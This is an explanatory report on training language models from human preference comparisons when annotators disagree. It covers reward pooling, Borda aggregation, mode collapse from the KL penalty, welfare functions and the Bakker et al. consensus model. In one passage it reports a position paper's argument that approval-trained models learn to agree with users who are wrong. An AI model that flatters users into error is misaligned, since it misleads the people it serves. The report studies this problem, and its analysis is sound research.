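# Diverse preference optimisation: training language models when people disagree

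## How preference training works, and where disagreement enters

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then train it further so that its answers suit the people who use it. Much of the second stage relies on people comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. Developers then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people chose. The best-known version of this preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

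The people who do the comparing, the annotators, often disagree. If the prompt is a geometry problem, one of them may simply be wrong. If it asks for a poem, or for advice on a moral question, two annotators who pick different answers may both be reporting accurately what they prefer. The standard method pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single score to all of them, so these differences come out as an average. Diverse preference optimisation, taken broadly, covers the methods that do something else with the differences. (The phrase also has a narrower use: Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, give the name to one particular method, whose purpose is to stop a model from repeating itself.)

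### The standard procedure

Preference training starts with a reference model, which developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. For a prompt x, this model gives every possible answer y a probability, π_ref(y|x). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the steps that follow.

The developers sample pairs of answers from the reference model and show them to annotators, who mark the better answer in each pair. OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early large application of this procedure. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers per prompt, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, the team collected only one label for most comparisons,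 so it could not tell whether the contractors would have disagreed about those pairs.

Next the developers turn the comparisons into scores. They nearly always assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a reward r and the chance that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

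Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50:50, a gap of 0.41 gives 60:40 and a gap of 1.39 gives 80:20. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary. The developers then train a network, the reward model, to minimise

−Σ log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

over all the comparisons in the dataset. The annotator's identity appears nowhere in this expression. A comparison from one person counts exactly like a comparison from another, and two people who contradict each other pull the same number in opposite directions.

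The last step trains the language model itself. During this training it is the policy, π, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Developers want answers with high rewards, but they also want the policy to stay close to the reference model, partly because the reward model is only accurate for text of the kind that annotators saw. So they maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over answers that the policy produces. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models coincide and grows as they part. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

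This problem has an exact solution, and most of what follows depends on it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Fix a prompt, add a multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and differentiate with respect to π(y). The result is

r(y) − β[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

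π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference model, reweighted by the exponential of reward over β. A small β makes the reweighting severe.

This report uses β for the strength of the KL penalty, as do Rafailov and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, multiply the KL term by β⁻¹, so a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty, and β = 0.1 here corresponds to β = 10 there. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps β as the penalty strength but does much of its algebra in terms of λ = 1/β.

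Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is expensive and can be unstable. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets to the same target by a shorter route. Rearrange the solution above so that the reward stands alone:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Now put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. Only differences between rewards matter there, so the Z(x) terms cancel, and what remains contains nothing but the policy and the reference model. The developers can therefore train the policy directly on the comparison pairs, by minimising

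−E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

with y_w the winner and y_l the loser of each pair. There is no separate reward model, but there is still a reward, implicit in the ratio of the two probabilities, and it is still one reward for everybody. "Single-reward training" below means either version.

### Ten annotators, three answers

Suppose ten annotators judge three answers to one prompt, A, B and C. Six get a utility of 1 from A, 0.7 from C and 0 from B. The other four get 1 from B, 0.6 from C and 0 from A. The two camps have opposite favourites, but both find C a decent compromise. Every annotator judges every pair of answers without error.

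The six prefer A to B, A to C and C to B, and the four prefer the reverse in each case. Each comparison therefore splits 60:40, and the reward model receives only those three splits.

Halpern and colleagues show that when each answer can take any score, the best Bradley–Terry fit makes each answer's average predicted win rate equal its average observed one. It follows that the rewards rank the answers by Borda score, the average share of people who prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. The same condition gives the rewards in this example. By symmetry, C's reward is 0, A's is some value t, and B's is −t. The predicted probability that A beats C is σ(t), and the predicted probability that A beats B is σ(2t). These must add up to the sum of A's observed win rates, 0.6 + 0.6. So σ(t) + σ(2t) = 1.2, which gives t ≈ 0.27.

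If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability, the formula for the best policy supplies the rest.

| Answer | Utility for the six | Utility for the four | Mean utility | Average win rate | Pooled reward | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 60% | +0.27 | 42.7% | 93.4% |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 50% | 0 | 32.5% | 6.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 40% | −0.27 | 24.8% | 0.4% |

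At β = 0.1, the trained model gives A about 93% of the time, although A has no value for four in ten annotators. The model gives those annotators' favourite answer about once in 250 attempts, and the answer acceptable to everyone about once in 16.

### Lost once in the pooling

Information is first lost when the reward is fitted, before the policy is trained. Suppose the two camps were replaced by ten people with no settled view, each of whom picks A over B, A over C and C over B six times in ten. The pooled votes would be the same on average, and so would the reward. Single-reward training therefore gives the same result for a firmly divided group and a uniformly hesitant one, even though they are very different groups to serve. Halpern and colleagues argue more generally that when annotators really disagree, fitting a reward is no longer only statistical estimation. It also becomes a way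 of aggregating preferences, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose.

The comparisons also don't record how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another. C has the highest mean utility of the three, and no annotator values it below 0.6, yet it comes second. Raising its utility to 0.99 for all ten people would not change the table's last four columns, because every annotator would still rank the answers in the same order.

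Some developers discard more than this. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label before fitting the reward, and treat the minority votes as noise. In the example, this would turn three 60:40 splits into three unanimous ones. The Bradley–Terry fit would then have no finite solution, so the gaps between the rewards would keep growing until something, such as the end of training, stopped them.

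Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that having several people label each example could reveal where annotators disagree, and that the average annotator's preference may be the wrong target in those cases. They gave the example of text that disproportionately affects a minority group, where one might want to give more weight to annotators from that group.

### Lost again in the sharpening

The second loss can occur with only two answers, A and B. Sixty per cent of annotators prefer A, forty per cent prefer B, and the reference model gives both equal probability. With only one pair to fit, the Bradley–Terry reward this time captures the split exactly, with a gap of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 between A and B. The trained policy's odds for A over B are then (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). At β = 1 the odds are 1.5, and the policy produces A 60% of the time. At β = 0.1 they are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and it produces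 A about 98% of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that in the general two-answer case, π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·p^(1/β) when a share p of people prefers y. They say developers typically use β values between 0.01 and 0.1 in RLHF and DPO. At those values, training raises the ratio between the two shares to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, an 80:20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% at β = 0.1.

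Researchers disagree about what causes this loss. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising expected reward and says the penalty counteracts it. The second account looks right on this narrow question, because the penalty is what keeps the policy from dropping the minority's answer entirely. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that without the penalty, even a 51:49 vote leads the policy to give the majority's answer every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the same result for any number of answers.

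Slocum and colleagues are still right that the KL penalty combines a bonus for spreading probability widely with a penalty for outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, and that β scales both. Raising β to preserve the spread of opinion also holds the policy closer to the reference model, which, as Lanchantin and colleagues observe, is less well aligned with what people want. Developers therefore keep β low, and the trained model loses that spread.

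These calculations also depend heavily on the assumption that the reference model is indifferent. Xiao and colleagues show that the policy's split matches the reward model's only if β = 1 and the reference model is uniform. With the same 60:40 vote and β = 1, if the reference model favours A by 90:10, the policy gives A 93% of the time. If the reference model favours B by 90:10, the policy gives A, the majority's choice, only 14% of the time. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of full-length answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference probability of one answer against the other was very often close to 0 or 1. They suspect that differences in length are the cause, since the probability of a text is a product with one factor per token (a word or piece of a word). Assuming equal reference probabilities is probably reasonable for one-word options on a survey question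 but not for essays.

Real training also stops short of the exact optimum, which can leave more of the spread in place. But training can also remove more of the spread than the optimum would. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, which deals with rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid, argues that when a network cannot represent the ideal policy, a small β drives it towards ever fewer of the valid answers. That prediction is qualitative, and the percentages above are likewise a reliable guide to the direction of the effect but not to its exact size.

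Sharpening is sometimes desirable. In an example from Rafailov and colleagues, a model should not assert a misconception in half of its answers just because half of the public believes it. Similarly, if the 40% in a 60:40 vote were careless rather than holding a different view, moving to 98:2 corrects their errors. But the same arithmetic applies to a geometry problem and to a question of taste, and the pooled reward does not distinguish between them.

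### Differences between people, variety among answers

"Diversity" has two meanings in this literature. Preference diversity means that people differ in which answers they prefer, while output diversity means that one model gives varied answers to the same prompt. In the example, the split between the six and the four is preference diversity, which exists before any model is trained. Output diversity is how often the trained model departs from its usual answer.

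A policy can produce diverse outputs without taking account of everyone's preferences, and vice versa. If a policy always gives A but words it a hundred different ways, its output is diverse by most textual measures, yet it does nothing for the four annotators who dislike A. A policy that always gives C takes account of all ten people with no output diversity. A system that knows its users can give A to each of the six and B to each of the four, so that everyone gets their first choice without seeing a second answer. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) make the same distinction in their survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Generating many different answers does not guarantee that the answers cover positions people actually hold, and where a population strongly agrees, a model that nearly always gives the same answer may be entirely appropriate.

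The two get confused partly because sharpening reduces both. Slocum and colleagues give the case of a writer who has no strong preference between two synonyms, so no disagreement between people is involved. But if the comparisons lean 55:45 towards one word, a policy trained at β = 0.1 uses that word about 88% of the time, and at β = 0.01 practically always. A method that weakens the sharpening will bring back the rarer synonym and may bring back the minority's opinion too. It cannot restore anything that the pooling removed, because it works from the same single reward.

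### The competing answers

Researchers have proposed five main ways to improve on this. Bakker and colleagues (2022) predict how far each person would agree with a candidate text and combine the predictions by an explicit rule. In the example, this selects C if the predictions are accurate and the rule is the mean. A second approach trains the model to improve the result for whichever group fares worst; MinMax-DPO, as Liu and colleagues describe it, minimises the largest regret of any subgroup. A third tries to match the spread of opinion, so that if six people favour A and four favour B, the model gives A about 60% of the time and B about 40%. A fourth learns a separate reward for each person or group, usually from a small sample of their choices, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists several such personalised reward models. Lanchantin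 and colleagues keep the single reward and train the policy towards the less common answers among those that score well, which addresses lost output diversity but does not change how preferences are pooled.

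## The case for one reward, and what it does with disagreement

Developers have practical reasons for fitting one reward to everybody, and several still hold when annotators disagree. The most basic is that data are scarce. Suppose a thousand annotators make ten comparisons each, and everyone prefers short answers 60% of the time. An estimate from one person's ten comparisons has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, too large to tell 60% from 50%. Pooling all ten thousand comparisons reduces the error to half a point. Real datasets can hold even less per person. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say that when annotators are unlabelled and may contribute only one comparison each, a developer has no hope of sorting them into groups with separate rewards. Pooling is sensible if people mostly want the same thing, and Halpern and colleagues accept that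 it has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

Pooling can also work when people disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the pooled reward ranks answers by mean utility if people's departures from the mean are independent draws from the same distribution for every answer, with a mild condition on its shape. Ordinary carelessness plausibly meets these conditions. The ten annotators in the previous section don't, because their utilities range from 0 to 1 for A but only from 0.6 to 0.7 for C.

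A single reward also gives the developer one standard to publish, test and answer for. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make a moral argument for a common standard. They want every model to respect a fixed floor, with training that maximises competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, models may vary in language, conventions and legitimate trade-offs between values. One of their examples is bribery. Where people treat informal payments as normal, fitting a model to local preferences would push it towards helping to arrange them.

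But Kazeev and Phan don't defend pooled comparisons as the way to set the standard. They endorse the criticism that standard RLHF averages disagreement away and so implicitly settles whose values count. They also argue that approval is a bad guide to accuracy, because models trained on it learn to agree with users who are wrong. They would measure accuracy by calibration tests and forecasting scores instead. Their position paper draws on history and social science and reports no experiments on rewards. They concede one difficulty with the floor, which is that where a government requires models to assert something false, a developer must either obey or leave the market.

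The last advantage of pooled rewards is that they tend to favour answers nearly everyone can accept over answers that some people love and others hate. How far this is true depends on what the fit computes.

### Borda scores and majority contests

The previous section relied on the fact that pooled rewards rank answers by Borda score. To see why they do, suppose the developer knows the share of annotators P(y ≻ z) who prefer y to z, for every pair of answers, and draws the pairs independently from a fixed pool. Suppose also that each answer can take any score. The Bradley–Terry loss is then

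−E[ P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) ]

and setting its derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

E_z[ P(y ≻ z) ] = E_z[ σ(r(y) − r(z)) ]

The left side is y's Borda score. Because σ is increasing, the right side is an increasing function of r(y), and it is the same function for every answer, so the rewards must come in the same order as the Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues restate the ranking result for RLHF, adding a small penalty on large rewards that guarantees a solution exists and leaves the order unchanged.

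Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda score is its average percentile across the annotators' individual rankings. Six people rank A first and four rank it last, so A scores 0.6. Everyone ranks C in the middle, so C scores 0.5 and loses to A. C's higher mean utility doesn't affect its score.

So whether the compromise wins depends on the other answers in the pool. If we add a mediocre answer D, worth 0.3 to all ten people, everyone ranks it below C and above the other camp's favourite.

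| Answer | Mean utility | Borda score without D | Borda score with D | Majority contests won, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| D | 0.30 | – | 0.33 | 1 |

C now comes first because it beats D with all ten votes, although nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe the general tendency as favouring breadth of acceptability, and they report the classic complaint that it gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones.

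Pooling loses this tendency toward compromise if developers reduce the votes on each comparison to a majority label before the fit. Each comparison then counts as a full win for one side, so an answer's Borda score becomes the share of majority contests it wins, which gives the same ranking as the Copeland rule. In the table, C's 10–0 win over D counts no more than A's 6–4 win over C, and A stays first. The Copeland rule guarantees that an answer that beats every other by a majority comes first, which the Borda rule doesn't. But developers who train on majority labels can't defend pooling by arguing that it finds the compromise.

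The choice of pool can also change how answers are ranked. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that in effect scores each answer by its average win share against the sampled pool. They construct preferences with a consistent majority order for which the choice of pool alone can put the best answer in any place except last. If preferences strengthen steadily along a single order, as the Bradley–Terry model requires, the pool can't change the ranking, but it can still change the gaps between answers. Under further conditions on the preferences, they prove that sampling more heavily from the top answers widens the gaps between them, so a developer who collects new comparisons on the answers the model already gives most often will get a more concentrated policy.

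Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who understand the Borda rule can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the original example with three answers, suppose the four people who like B claim to prefer C to B. C's score rises to 0.7, C overtakes A, and the four get an answer with a utility of 0.6 for them instead of zero. This lie also raises the group's mean utility, but there is no reason to expect misreporting to do so in general.

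### Why comparisons don't reveal mean utility

A better way of fitting the reward can't be relied on to repair the A-over-C result, because the problem lies in the comparisons themselves. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic procedure can always recover the order of mean utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. They give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the grant.

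Noise in people's choices helps a little, because someone who cares strongly will choose more consistently. Suppose each person has utilities u between 0 and 1 and prefers y to z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). Here η is the inverse temperature of the annotators' choices, and a high η means that even small differences in utility settle the choice. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, the letter used here for the KL penalty.) Take η = 5, and suppose twenty per cent of people value y at 1 and z at 0, while the other eighty per cent value z at 0.1 and y at 0. The minority picks y about 99% of the time and the majority about 38% of the time, so the pooled vote is almost exactly even. A population indifferent between the two answers would produce the same vote, even though y has a mean utility of 0.20 in the first population and z only 0.08.

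Because σ flattens as the difference in utility grows, a strong preference adds less to the vote than its size warrants. If the chance of choosing y rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, the pooled share would give the mean difference exactly. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this underweighting can be good or bad. It works against students who need the grant, but it also limits the influence of a few people with extreme preferences.

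Collecting slightly more data from each person would help. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which one comparison per annotator isn't enough to identify the mix of preference types in the population, but two are enough under mild conditions, as long as each annotator's comparisons are kept together.

### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz and colleagues ask whether a method satisfies users on average, which is a weaker requirement than protecting minorities. They measure this by distortion, which is the highest mean utility any policy could reach divided by the mean utility of the trained policy, for the population that makes this ratio largest. They assume the noisy choices just described and unlimited comparisons. In the example with y and z, a rule that chose z would get a mean utility of 0.08 when 0.20 was possible, a ratio of 2.5.

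That is close to the worst that the best rule must accept. With one comparison per person, Gölz and colleagues prove, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when the number of answers is large. This comes to about 2.5 at η = 5 and 5 at η = 10. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to hold its own in votes against any rival policy, achieves this bound exactly.

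Single-reward training does worse. With no limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, its distortion grows at least in proportion to η when η is large, and never exceeds the square of the expression above. That square is about 6.4 at η = 5 and 25 at η = 10. Gölz and colleagues prove the bound by enclosing the curve σ between two straight lines, and the ratio of the lines' slopes is the expression above. Nash learning can be compared with the best policy directly, so this ratio enters its bound once. A Borda winner has only beaten the others on average against the pool, so the proof has to compare it with the best policy through the pool, which brings in the ratio twice.

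Limiting the KL divergence can make the worst-case distortion of single-reward training grow exponentially in η. In the example that shows this, nearly all the comparisons involve an answer c that the reference model almost never gives. The fitted reward gets those comparisons right at the expense of a and b, which are rarely compared with each other and end up in the wrong order. The KL limit keeps the policy from moving to c, so it has to choose between a and b. DPO has the same problem because it is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis, but Nash learning keeps its guarantee under the KL limit.

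These bounds describe worst cases and don't measure how deployed models behave. In the A/B/C example, always giving A falls short of the optimum by a factor of 0.66/0.60, or 1.1. The exponential result also depends on comparing answers very different from those the reference model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the comparisons come from the reference model itself, as in the textbook procedure. Applying the bounds to a real model requires knowing η, which can't be inferred from pooled comparisons because halving everyone's utilities and doubling η leaves every vote the same. The bounds do show that unlimited data would not remove the problem, and that Nash learning has the better guarantee.

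Siththaranjan and colleagues measured an effect of pooling, though with two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people. Annotators had picked the more helpful answer in half of a public dataset and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on all the data, then tested it on prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. It scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of those prompts. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness half did so for 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. They then had the reward model predict a spread of scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of the spread. The better of two versions reduced the share of prompts where the harmful answer ranked higher to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary pooled reward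 model.

### Near-duplicate answers

Language models produce many versions of the same answer, with small changes of wording or order, and Borda scores depend on how many of these versions are in the pool. Suppose we add two slightly clumsier wordings of B to the pool of A, B and C, and every annotator ranks them just below the original. B wins every comparison with them, so its Borda score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, while A stays at 0.6 and C moves to 0.55. B now has the highest reward, although it has the lowest mean utility of the original three and loses 60:40 to both A and C.

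This violates robustness to approximate clones, a property Halpern and colleagues define. It requires that an answer and its near-copy get nearly the same reward, and that adding the copy barely change the rewards of the answers already present.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a fix that keeps the single reward. The method places the answers in a space where distance measures dissimilarity, then weights each answer by the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer. The loss for each pair is multiplied by the weights of both answers, so answers that are crowded together each count for less. If the answers are spread evenly, the weights are equal and the method reduces to the standard fit.

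In the example, suppose the three wordings of B share a weight equal to that of A or C. If an answer compared with itself counts as a tie, the weighted scores are 0.57 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.50 for C, so A is first again. B still gains from the duplicates, because all ten people prefer its original wording to the clumsier ones. The theorem behind the method rules this out by assuming that preferences change smoothly with distance, so two nearly identical answers split the vote nearly evenly. If the split is exactly even, the weighting completely cancels the effect of the duplicates.

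The repair depends on how distance between answers is measured. Halpern and colleagues say that the developer no longer has to detect duplicates but does have to specify when two answers are close. If the measure places two opposed political answers close together because they share most of their words, the weighting will treat a real disagreement as repetition.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

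If every annotator prefers one answer to another, a pooled reward should score the preferred answer higher. It does so when each answer can take any score independently of the others, because Borda scores respect unanimity. But a real reward model has to score answers it hasn't seen, so it computes scores from features of the text, which ties the scores of different answers together.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that unanimity can then fail. For example, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, detail and clarity. Six annotators like detail, four dislike it just as strongly, and all ten like clarity a little.

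| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Utility for the six | Utility for the four | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0.46 |
| L | 1.8 | 1 | 1.90 | −1.70 | 0.35 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.006 |

Everyone prefers N to M, but the best Bradley–Terry fit to all six pairs gives detail a weight of about 0.23 and clarity a weight of about −0.06, so N gets the lower reward. The negative weight on clarity comes from the comparison between K and L. The vote on that pair is 60:40, the same as for K against M, although K and L differ by only 0.2 in detail and K and M differ by 2. A weight on detail alone would make the reward gap between K and L too small, so the fit widens it by penalising clarity, which L has and K lacks. The unanimous vote for N raises the clarity weight only slightly, because N and M differ so little in clarity.

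The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses. It assumes that the features are fixed and that both the reward and each annotator's own ranking are linear in them. Ge and colleagues also prove that taking majority labels first doesn't help, since every linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can override a unanimous preference. They construct a linear rule that avoids this. It fills the ranking from the top, taking answers in order of how many others they beat by majority vote, and places an answer only where a linear reward can put it without contradicting a unanimous vote.

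In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) report an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but say that it can be corrected and the theorem stands. They also describe later work by Hollender and Kraiczy, which shows that the failure also occurs with rewards that are polynomials of limited degree. The same work shows that the reward respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, though it can still contradict majorities.

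It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Developers often train the features along with the reward, and Halpern and colleagues regard the fixed-feature model as a convenient special case. They add that perfect unanimity is unlikely, and that the result matters because every standard voting rule passes this test. Nasipuri and colleagues offer some evidence from real data. Their method looks for a linear reward that needs only small corrections to individual scores to respect unanimous and majority preferences. On Machine Deliberation, a dataset that records each annotator's choices, the resulting reward violated 16.12% fewer of these preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry fit. So linear rewards do contradict people's shared preferences on real data, and this method left more than four-fifths of the contradictions in place. The figure combines majority and unanimous preferences,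 so it doesn't show how often the rewards violate unanimous ones, which is the more serious error.

### Training on vote shares

The simplest repair is to stop discarding the minority's votes. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, replace each majority label with an estimate of the share of people who prefer the first answer:

(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the two answers, and c controls how strongly the estimate leans towards one half when votes are few. With c = 1, a vote of 101 to 9 gives 0.91, a vote of 14 to 9 gives 0.60 and a vote of 15 to 14 gives 0.52. Training on majority labels would treat all three as 1. The developers then minimise the usual DPO loss in both directions, weighting one direction by the estimated share and the other by the remainder.

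Apart from the adjustment by c, this is the same as keeping every vote as a separate comparison, so it only reverses the change from Borda to Copeland. In the A/B/C example, A still has the highest reward.

Scoring answers by win share, as IPO does, also reduces the sharpening. With A, B and C equally common in the pool and in the reference model, Chen and colleagues' formula gives A 56%, C 29% and B 15% when β = 0.1. The Bradley–Terry reward at the same β gave the same order but put A at 93%. Win shares differ by less than Bradley–Terry rewards do, so the same β sharpens the policy less. A developer could get a similar policy from the Bradley–Terry reward by raising β to about 0.4.

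Cho and colleagues tested their method on posts and comments from an online forum, with votes from its readers. They measured how often an automatic judge, AlpacaEval, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before preference training. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, the vote-based version of DPO won 53.4% of comparisons on forum prompts and ordinary DPO won 52.9%, a difference well within the reported error of about two points. The gap was large for LLaMA 7B. The vote-based version won 51.8% on forum prompts and ordinary DPO won 42.1%, while on a second set of prompts they won 55.4% and 32.7% respectively.

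Most of that gain doesn't seem to come from the vote counts. Another variant of DPO ignores them and assumes that every label has the same fixed chance of being wrong. With that chance set to 0.3, LLaMA 7B reached 48.4% and 52.1% on the same two tests. With it set to 0.1, the model reached only 42.3% and 35.0%, little better than with ordinary DPO. Softening every label by the same, large enough amount therefore recovered much of what ordinary DPO had lost, and the vote counts added about three points on each test. Because the judge gives one verdict per pair, these win rates can't show whether the outvoted people prefer the new model.

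## Predicting each person's agreement: the consensus model of Bakker et al.

Every repair in the previous section still gives each answer one score for everybody. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) instead score each answer separately for each person. Their system, built at the AI laboratory DeepMind, writes statements for small groups of people who may disagree about politics.

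The pooled reward r(x,y) becomes r(x,o,y), where o is one person's written opinion. The model can now score the same draft differently for two people who disagree, because it can learn that people with opposite opinions tend to prefer different drafts.

### From written opinions to a group statement

The researchers wrote 152 questions about British public affairs, such as whether to stop MPs from having second jobs. They gave these as examples to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, which generated 3,500 more. After removing questions that were nonsensical, too technical or likely to provoke discriminatory views, they had 2,922. They trained on 2,320 of them and reserved 300 for tests on familiar topics and 302 for tests on topics absent from the training set.

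Training and testing involved 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 groups of four or five. Each member spent up to five minutes writing an opinion on a question. Chinchilla then generated statements for the group from the question and the opinions. Every member rated each statement for agreement and for quality, each on a seven-point scale, and later rated them all again. The researchers excluded about a third of participants from the training data because their two sets of ratings differed too much.

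Bakker et al. trained two models on the ratings. The drafting model is Chinchilla, fine-tuned on statements that participants had rated as well written. They didn't select for agreement at this stage because they wanted the drafts to keep taking different stances. The main text and the appendix differ on the quality threshold. According to the main text, they kept statements with a mean quality of 6 or higher. According to the appendix, they kept those above 5 for training and applied the cut-off of 6 only to the data for checking the model. The appendix is probably accurate, since it also reports that 5 worked best of the five thresholds they tried. They trained the final version on 3,880 statements.

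The reward model is another copy of Chinchilla, with an extra layer that outputs a number. It takes the question, one person's opinion and one draft as input. Each participant rated six drafts, which makes 15 pairs, and the model learns to predict which draft in a pair that participant rated higher. It uses the same kind of loss as ordinary reward training. The main text and the appendix again differ on the details. According to the main text, the researchers removed only tied pairs, but according to the appendix they also removed pairs whose ratings were one point apart, because this made training faster and predictions better. 10,434 pairs remained.

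To write a statement for a new group, the drafting model produces 16 drafts and the reward model scores each one once per member, so a group of five needs 80 predictions. A welfare function combines each draft's five scores into one, and the group sees the draft with the highest result. Varied drafts help this process accommodate members' different preferences, since selection would make little difference if all 16 took the same position.

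The reward model takes a person's opinion as input rather than their name, so it can make predictions for people whose ratings it has never seen. Bakker and colleagues recruited new participants for every session. A developer can also change the welfare function without retraining anything, which isn't possible once training has built a pooled reward into the policy.

### Combining the predictions

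Any welfare function that satisfies six standard conditions, Bakker and colleagues note, belongs to the isoelastic family:

W_α(u₁, …, u_n) = [ (1/n) · Σ u_i^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α)) for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

W₁(u₁, …, u_n) = (u₁ · u₂ · … · u_n)^(1/n)

Here u_i is the utility of person i, measured by their predicted agreement, and α is the degree of aversion to inequality. A little extra utility for person i counts in proportion to u_i^(−α). At α = 0, it counts the same whoever receives it, and W is the mean (the utilitarian rule). At α = 1, it counts twice as much for someone with half the utility, and W is the geometric mean (the Bernoulli–Nash rule). As α grows without limit, only the lowest utility matters (the max-min rule). Bakker and colleagues connect this last rule with the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for arrangements that do most for the worst-off.

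Applied to the true utilities of the ten annotators in the running example, the family gives these scores:

| Answer | α = 0 (mean) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (geometric mean) | α = ∞ (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

C ranks first for every value of α, although the pooled reward ranked A first. The rules disagree only when the majority values a compromise less. If the six valued C at 0.5 instead of 0.7, its mean would fall to 0.54 and the utilitarian rule would choose A. Rules with α above about 0.17 would still choose C, because four people get nothing from A.

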